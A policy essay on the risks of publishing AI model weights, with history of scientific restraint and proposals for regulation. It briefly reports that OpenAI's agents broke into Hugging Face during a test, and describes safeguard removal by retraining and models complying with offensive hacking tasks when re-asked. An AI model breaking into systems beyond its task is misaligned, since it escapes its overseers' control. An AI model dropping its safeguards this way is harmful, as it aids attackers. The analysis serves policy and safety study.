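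Open weights defeat limits on a model's release sooner than they defeat a decision not to build it. Suppose the leading developers have a model with a dangerous ability and sell it only behind strong safeguards, and an outside developer three months behind them publishes the weights of its own model. After three months, anyone can have the same ability without the safeguards. If the leaders had instead declined to build a model that was still a year away, the outsider would need at least fifteen months to produce one.

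Publishing a model's weights determines how many people have an ability once it exists, but does not by itself cause the ability to be built sooner. If Meta matched the leaders with a closed model, it could still screen users and cut off abusers, so the leaders' safeguards would lose only part of their value. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, the leaders' safeguards no longer protect anyone from the abilities that the model shares with theirs.

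Published weights indirectly weaken restraint in building AI. A new company can start from Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of from scratch, which increases the number of outside developers.

### When any one developer can release

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether the action would be good. The action happens if even one of them thinks it would be. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic judgement, and the more people there are, the further that judgement is likely to be from the truth.

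Suppose ten developers each have a model that would be dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Although each developer is right nine times out of ten, at least one will probably release the weights. To bring the chance of a release down to 10%, each developer would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

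In practice, developers' judgements are correlated because they read the same research and run many of the same tests. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a release would be only 10%. If they judged together half the time and separately the other half, it would be about 38%. The average number of mistaken releases is one whether judgements are independent, partly shared or fully shared, but shared judgement makes the mistakes more likely to happen together. This is better here because the first published copy causes most of the harm and the other nine add little. However, a fault in a common test could lead all ten developers to make the same mistake. If that fault tripled the chance of error to 30%, a release would still be less than half as likely as with ten independent judges.

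The curse assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and differs only in judgement, but Moonshot also has a commercial reason to publish. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets the model spread on other companies' hardware. Keeping weights private is therefore a larger sacrifice for a developer short of chips than for OpenAI or Google.

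The leading Chinese developers were still releasing model weights in November. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face early that month, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and Z.ai had already released those of GLM-5.3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with twelve open ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, so Alibaba has apparently kept its July promise to open Qwen3.8. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes a growing number of Chinese companies releasing their models openly. With Amazon, at least five developers now publish the weights of strong models. If each of the five decided independently and had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance of at least one mistaken release would be 41%, and they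 face the decision again with every new model.

### Evidence of misuse

The clearest harm so far comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also say that people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. The attackers might have managed it with a closed model too. The risk that matters for policy is the harm that an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools.

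Government tests suggest that the safeguards on open models add little protection against hacking. Kimi K3 attempted all the offensive work that UK AISI and CAISI gave it in July. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when AISI asked again. One full attempt at AISI's 32-step simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

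The evidence on biology comes from tests of what models know and will answer. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models, and added that anyone running an open model can bypass its safeguards anyway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* measured added risk by giving Beam and the twelve open models the same biology tests. It recorded refusals separately from wrong answers, so that a model that knew an answer but refused to give it would not be counted as lacking that knowledge. Beam's developers concluded that it had only a limited effect on the risk from biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

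Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing open models is a sensible way to judge one release, but it works badly for a series, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more useful to an attacker than the best open model before it, ten successive releases can raise that usefulness by 63% without any of them looking like a large step. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically check the cumulative change.

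### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with poor results. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections. Casper and colleagues think enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is therefore to make doing so slow and expensive.

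The more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can restore an ability the model never acquired. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which O'Brien and others screened training text in several stages. The screening used less than 1% as much compute as training and greatly reduced the model's knowledge of biological risks, but it also removed many harmless documents. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist later tampering far better than models patched after training, and perform as well on unrelated tasks.

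Filtering does not always work. Another team found it ineffective on gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison. It seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science and worst for narrow topics or attitudes such as readiness to refuse. Users can also give the model the missing information.

Cybersecurity is harder still, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot filtered cybersecurity data out of parts of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering. That drop is a real sacrifice for a company that competes on coding, but it reduces the danger only slightly. Even with the filtering, the model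 roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule makes one company's restraint depend on what the others have built. If the leaders stopped improving their models' hacking ability, keeping its word would require Moonshot to stop publishing improvements once it caught up. But the rule doesn't account for safeguards, so it lets Moonshot give everyone an ability that Anthropic has so far offered only to customers it can monitor and cut off.

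### The dispute of July 2026

Many American companies side with the developers that publish weights. On 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both wary of open weights, and that critics such as David Sacks saw a danger of regulatory capture. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others published a letter supporting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic was the only one of the founder network's four companies that had not signed.

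The laboratory heads who agreed in September on how fast to build AI had disagreed in July about releasing model weights. A company can, without contradiction, support slower training and oppose restrictions on publishing weights. OpenAI and Google also gave up little by signing, because they keep their own best models closed.

The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. It argues against restrictions on the grounds that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a critical technology in a few companies' hands.

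Releasing weights does help outside scrutiny, because some safety research needs direct access to a model's parameters. DeepSeek's R1, for example, gave independent researchers a near-frontier model to study. But a developer can give vetted researchers that access without publishing the weights, and can still act if they find something alarming. Private access does not help with concentrated power, because the developer chooses who gets it.

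The summer's best-known break-in, an accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, supports the argument about defence. When Hugging Face investigated, leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Withholding can also delay the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how quickly different groups find a substitute for a model they cannot have. If a group finds one at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it has one after t years is

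1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal or copy, and at 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both chances to 100%, helping the defenders more than the sophisticated attackers. But amateur attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute, would gain the most. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to releasing weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The analysis therefore does not settle the dispute, but it does show that we can infer little about amateurs from an argument about state hackers.

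*The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* objects that restrictions on open weights are misdirected, because researchers also removed safeguards from a closed model, using the retraining service its developer sold. This is a weakness in closed models, but their developers can inspect the training data, refuse the job or end the service.

### Amodei's case for testing

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied ever wanting a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse by terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is an authoritarian army with better AI, which has nothing to do with open weights because a government could train such a model in secret.

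He wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but not for the weaker models of start-ups and universities. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published that June, sets out the fuller plan. Qualified outsiders would test for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. Nobody can reverse a release once the weights are public, so open models have to be tested beforehand.

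Testing of this kind would directly address the unilateralist's curse by replacing many separate judgements with a shared one. It would have to cover every developer able to publish weights, and Amodei accepts that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part.

Applying the same test to open and closed models can still favor one kind, depending on what the testers examine. If they test each model as its maker runs it, with filters and monitoring in place, an open model may pass and then become dangerous soon after publication, when users can remove those safeguards. If they test what a skilled attacker could get out of it, a closed model might pass because of its safeguards while an equally capable open one fails. The second method assesses the danger correctly, but it would also protect Anthropic's business, so critics have some reason to be suspicious.

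Z.ai has the opposite commercial interest, but its framework with Concordia AI reaches much the same conclusion. Tse and colleagues say that developers should assess an open model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could turn it into, and should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They recommend staged or restricted release if the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and suspending release if the model crosses a red line. The framework is voluntary, but stricter treatment of open weights is now harder to dismiss as an American ploy.

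### Whether the lag gives defenders time to prepare

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. The lag would then be valuable even if every model eventually became public.

It helps only if defenders finish in time. In Commey's model, they must do so before the weights are published and before attackers find another route. Let defenders complete their work at an average rate of μ per year, let attackers find substitutes at the rate λ, and let τ be the time until publication in years. The chance that the defenders finish first is

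μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose that repairs take three months on average, so μ is 4, and keep λ at Commey's 0.95.

| Time before the weights are public | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 14% |
| 3 months | 57% |
| 4 months | 65% |
| 7 months | 76% |

By this estimate, Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for most defenders, though those who already had access through its partner scheme could make some use of it. The lag of several months helps defenders much more. Even an unlimited delay would give them only an 81% chance, because attackers may find a substitute first.

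These figures describe one typical defender. A software company might repair a flaw within days, while a hospital with old equipment might take years to install the repair, and an attacker can choose the hospital. Defenders also need access to the closed model. A laboratory can help the people who maintain important software prepare during the lag by giving them a dangerous model early, but the lag helps no one prepare if the laboratory keeps the model entirely to itself.

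A lag of a few months between closed and open models would achieve very little in biology. Amodei fears that capable models could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take several years even in the best case. He compares this to the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. He may be wrong about how much a model would help, and he wants tests to settle that. If he is right, no lag yet measured would be long enough to prepare a defence, and safety would depend on keeping the dangerous knowledge out of every model with published weights.

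## Earlier scientific restraint and the people outside it

Scientists have tried to hold back dangerous work that others could also do. From 1939 some physicists tried to keep discoveries about nuclear fission out of print. In 1974 molecular biologists paused certain genetic experiments, and from 2015 expert groups asked researchers not to create babies from edited embryos. Those outside these efforts included a friendly laboratory in Paris, a scientist in Shenzhen and the Soviet state.

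### Nuclear fission and the French refusal

Splitting a uranium nucleus with a neutron releases energy. If it also releases more neutrons, they can split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power an electrical grid or a bomb. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. On 2 February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission did release extra neutrons.

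Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, thought this was nonsense. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be careful. Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought the conservative thing was "to assume that it would happen".

Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs what followed. Szilard's letter said only that a cable might come later, and the French did not reply. Two days afterwards Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission but did not mention secrecy. In March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay publication because most of his colleagues wanted to.

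At the end of March, Szilard's friends sent the physicists in Paris a proper offer. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay publication. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan would work, so the main agreement still needed was from the French.

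Joliot-Curie answered within about a week that he would publish. He believed in open science, and he could hardly imagine everyone keeping to a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. Joliot-Curie also risked losing the credit and, with it, funding for research on nuclear power. An American news release had wrongly suggested that others had already announced his discovery.

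On 22 April *Nature* published his team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

Secrecy is a weakest-link problem, because one published paper informs everybody. In early 1939 only the teams in Paris and New York were counting the neutrons released by fission, yet the French team's refusal was enough to end the plan to keep the results secret. Weart says the plan came "within an inch of success", which seems generous. Fission was discovered in Germany, and physicists there could have counted the neutrons themselves, so French silence would probably have delayed them only by months.

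Szilard wanted the Americans to withhold their results even if the French kept publishing. He argued that Joliot-Curie would have to withhold his too, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. Columbia University published, so Szilard's prediction was never tested. In AI, the Chinese companies have so far kept publishing even though the leading American companies disclose much less.

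### The American censorship of 1940

A second attempt, within one country, went much better. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed to the element later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. The government offered no help; in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

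In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject.

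Breit had several advantages over Szilard. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. The committee expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, so a physicist who kept quiet would lose little credit. France was also falling to the Germans, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

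### What outsiders learned from the silence

Most early reactor designs needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient choice. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard and Fermi complied. German physicists later gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart concluded that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

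*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) attributes much less to secrecy. It argues that German graphite really was unsuitable because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. By its corrected figures, the best Siemens graphite had an absorption cross-section (a measure of how readily a nucleus captures a neutron) of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite made for Fermi's first reactor and 3.2 for pure carbon. Most of the American advantage came from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had nothing like it and badly needed its own coke for steel.

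The Germans also worked out part of the answer without Fermi, as Wilhelm Hanle of the University of Göttingen had found the boron in the graphite by April 1941. The army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Germans might have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth seeking, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it. A shortage of material apparently held them back more than a lack of information did. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Chinese developers' shortage of chips.

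Meanwhile the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov was trying to persuade his colleagues to resume nuclear research. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. In America, TIME reported the censorship publicly and noted that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

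Flerov's letter may not have made much difference. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a British report showing that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Nobody acted on it at first, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

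An openly published paper had already helped Soviet physicists in a more practical way. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee working in England, had described how to calculate the amount of uranium a chain reaction needs, and had wondered whether to publish it. Two Soviet physicists used his method to estimate that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms. Flerov could learn from the later silence that the Americans were taking a bomb seriously, but not how to make one. So secrecy withheld useful methods from outsiders while giving them a reason to look for those methods.

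An AI laboratory that went quiet could alarm its rivals in the same way. Observers in Beijing would have difficulty telling a company that had stopped training from one that was training in secret, unless someone both sides trusted could inspect the company.

### Recombinant DNA and the Soviet delegates

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, called to object, and a few months later Berg dropped the experiment.

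In July 1974, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the key technique, also signed.

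The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions for resuming the work. Almost a third of them came from outside the United States, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* calls the moratorium "voluntary and widely accepted".

Laboratories had several reasons to comply. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a field in which researchers trained in one another's laboratories and depended on a few public funders. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported much of the American work and even some of the best-known laboratories in Paris. The letter's request was also modest, since it covered only some experiments and the letter already called for a conference to reconsider them. The NIH later made the Asilomar precautions a condition of its grants, which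 helps explain why laboratories followed them, but this rule came too late to explain the original pause.

Not all the scientists involved agreed. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that James Watson opposed the pause at the meeting, though he had served on the committee behind the letter. Niels Jerne, a leading European immunologist whom Berg had invited to help organise the conference, stayed away. He said he was ill, but a colleague remembered him thinking that "the whole damn thing was wrong".

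Stanford and the University of California also had a financial interest, because they had applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises another article by Cobb, says that one of the organisers knew about the application but kept quiet because he feared people would see the conference as a way to get back to profitable work. The patent eventually brought in about $255 million.

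The NIH had much less power over companies, because withholding grants affected only people who wanted them. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. Its team used synthetic genes, which the rules treated more leniently than natural human ones. Rivals from Harvard had to take their experiment to a high-security laboratory in England.

The letter and the grants could not restrain a government that wanted weapons. At Asilomar the organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda, although one of them, David Baltimore, told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for it. A working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against such weapons, but the organisers left that out. By then, Cobb writes, the Soviet Union had already started a programme called FERMENT to develop biological weapons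 with recombinant DNA.

Three Soviet scientists attended the conference and concealed their links to weapons work, according to the South Seattle Emerald. Soviet biologists had agreed to help make weapons in return for much more money for their laboratories, which had suffered from decades of official hostility to genetics. The other delegates apparently suspected nothing, which suggests that meeting people in person is a poor way to discover what their government has forbidden them to say.

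The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force a month after Asilomar, did no better. It provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, went on to build a biological weapons programme that *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists) calls by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

The precautions still made accidents less likely in the laboratories that followed them, but the size of that benefit is uncertain. The experiments proved safer than many people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

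### Embryo editing and the people who knew

CRISPR, a gene-editing method developed in 2012, made it cheap to change DNA at a chosen place. A person who grows from an edited embryo can pass the change on to descendants. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore published an appeal in *Science* asking scientists not to attempt such heritable changes in patients for the time being. *Trust in Science* (2017) compares the process with that of the 1970s, when informal talks among colleagues also led to a published appeal and then to a larger conference.

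The conference took place in Washington that December, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of its hosts. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They did not say who would decide when that had happened. In 2017 a report from the US national academies added that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions. A determined scientist could read these statements as a list of requirements and decide for himself that he had met them.

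He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead and used CRISPR on embryos from couples in which the man had HIV, to try to disable CCR5, a gene that helps the virus enter cells. In November 2018, days before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that twin girls had been born. A third child was born in 2019.

He Jiankui knew people who had called for restraint. He had trained at Rice University and Stanford, and in January 2017 he attended a small meeting in Berkeley on the ethics of gene editing. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised one of his companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018, objected, and asked not to hear more. Michael Deem, his doctoral adviser at Rice, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent. Deem's lawyers later denied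 that he had done research on human subjects.

Stanford investigated three of its own scientists and concluded that they had taken no part and had expressed serious concerns to He. None of these people raised a public alarm before the births. It was not clear whom they should have told, and reporting a former student based on a private conversation is a serious step. They knew early because of their personal ties to He, but their objections did not stop him.

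Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade implanting genetically altered embryos, but they carried no serious penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen instead convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. An amendment that took effect in March 2021 made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

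A government also stopped the next scientist who wanted to implant edited embryos, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov. After he stated his intention in 2019, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he did not go ahead. Neither government had an evident military or economic reason to want edited babies, which made it easier to say no.

Patient demand may be harder to control. In November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of such techniques, drew attention to an investigation by the news site STAT into "three-person IVF", which adds a small amount of DNA from a second woman. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries without a ban now routinely offer it to foreigners.

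### How far the comparison with AI goes

The fission physicists held back publication but continued their research as fast as they could, which is closest to withholding model weights. The biologists gave up experiments, which is closer to pacing. The table compares the conditions each group faced with those in AI.

| Case | Who could do the work | Power of funders and journals | Governments that wanted the result |
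|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two teams on the key experiment | Weak internationally | Several, once they understood it |
| Fission in America, 1940 | A small number of laboratories | Strong, through journal editors | The United States, which also gained from secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small but growing field | Strong over laboratories that needed grants | The Soviet Union, for weapons |
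| Embryo editing, 2015–18 | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Weak until after the births | None evident |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | At least a dozen companies | Very weak | The United States and China |

These cases are too few to establish a general law, but they show that restraint can fail even when few people are capable of the work, since the fission plan failed with only two teams to coordinate. Restraint held better where outsiders needed something the restraining group controlled, such as a grant or space in a journal. It failed against a state that wanted the result and could pay for it in secret.

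AI companies do not need journals because they announce models on their own websites, so an editor who rejected a paper would not delay a product. They raise money from investors and customers, and academic funders have little influence over them because a leading model costs far more than those funders could provide.

The commercial reward is also much larger. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than 500 times what the recombinant DNA patent earned over its whole life. Breit could compensate a physicist for a delay by protecting the credit for a discovery, but nobody can easily guarantee that a company that holds back a model will regain its customers afterwards.

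Advanced AI is easier to restrict than embryo editing in one respect, because training a model takes huge numbers of chips, which are much harder to hide or replace than the small team and cooperative clinic He Jiankui needed. The Americans who knew about He's work had no agreed role in checking it. Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic now have such a role, but no comparable group is known to be working inside Moonshot or DeepSeek.

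## What could bind developers whom personal ties do not reach

AI developers need chips, customers and a government that lets them operate, though they do not depend on research grants as the molecular biologists of 1974 did. The US government can therefore give orders to Meta and withhold chips from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but only the Chinese government can give orders to the Chinese companies.

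### An American regulator

An act of Congress would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed with it. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a design for a regulator within a five-week period in the summer of 2026. The first three rows of the table follow Axios's comparison, and the last two are inferences from the designs.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The Federal Aviation Administration | FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
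| Who is in charge | The federal government | An industry body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
| Power over a release | Can block it from the first day | Voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling | Certifies companies and countries, and can limit their access to models and markets |
| Hold over Meta | Immediate | None until the reviews become compulsory | Depends on whether Washington requires certification |
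| Hold over DeepSeek | Only over what it offers in America | Only over what it offers in America | Only if it wants the access |

Hassabis's review body could start soonest, because voluntary reviews need no new law. Meta might join, since it signed the White House accord in September, but it could also leave. Of the three, only Amodei's agency could stop a Meta model on its first day.

Altman's forum is the most ambitious abroad, but it has less leverage over Chinese developers than it seems to. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, so the forum could hardly punish DeepSeek by taking Claude away. It could offer access as a reward, though DeepSeek might use that access to distill Claude.

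The three designs deal mainly with model releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so a check before release would have come too late. Amodei later proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. That rule would apply inside the laboratory, and enforcing it would require inspectors there.

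The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI. In private, according to Axios, officials admit that they cannot leave the companies entirely alone. Fearing cyberattacks, they restricted or delayed access to leading models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Next Web suggests that these interventions partly explain the timing of the founders' plans. Officials could presumably treat a Meta model the same way, but a company cannot plan around improvised orders, and the officials' successors may not issue them.

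Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong legislation is now much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Trump said on 19 November that he opposed strong rules to control the technology and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

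Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. For a strong law to pass before Trump leaves office in January 2029, many Republicans would have to vote for it or Trump would have to change his mind. The summer's interventions suggest that a bad enough scare could change his mind. Congress can hold hearings without his signature, and a committee could call Meta's chief scientist, who signed the July staff statement, to explain how his view differs from Zuckerberg's.

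### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

Without a statute, the participants can only make an agreement among themselves, and American competition law may forbid it, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and the classic example is an agreement to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, a promise by rivals to stop developing and selling products.

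Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' society whose ethics code banned competitive bidding argued that competing on price would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI laboratories because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought anything. But for a company to rely on that possibility, its lawyers would have to advise it to risk years of litigation.

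The risk depends on how the laboratories design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers check each leading model for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models once notified. Work resumes after the danger has been dealt with and the model meets set safety thresholds.

The legal risk is small if each laboratory decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement to prosecute, but high if the laboratories sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product. Felstead also points out that, in all such schemes, the firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause more likely to hold are also the best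 evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement.

The slowdown so far resembles the first of these arrangements, in which each laboratory decides for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own delays, and the four laboratory heads signed no common text. This probably keeps them from violating the Sherman Act, but it also leaves them with no obligations to one another.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance could reduce the uncertainty by specifying when a safety pause would qualify for the rule of reason. State attorneys general could still sue, and customers could still bring class actions for triple damages. Felstead prefers a statute that orders developers to stop at set thresholds, because developers obeying it would not be conspiring. He opposes a general antitrust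 exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

A narrow antitrust exemption would let the willing companies coordinate but leave Meta free to carry on. A legal duty to stop would do much more for a slowdown because it would solve the antitrust problem and also bind Meta, though neither measure would affect DeepSeek.

### Withholding chips

Chip controls are the main American tool for constraining Chinese developers without their consent. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It let them resume that summer, and in December Trump agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200.

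Treasury Secretary Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. That week the Commerce Department had tightened export controls again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

The controls seem to make compute scarcer, judging by the shortages at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Huawei. It is much harder to show that the controls have slowed the progress of Chinese models. The lag in published scores has stayed roughly the same since 2024, though it might have shrunk if Chinese laboratories had been able to buy whatever they wanted.

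Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, an effort he thought was probably many years behind. If companies short of compute are not buying chips they are allowed to buy, Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency is probably limiting their supply as well. Tighter American rules on the same chips would then matter less than they appear to.

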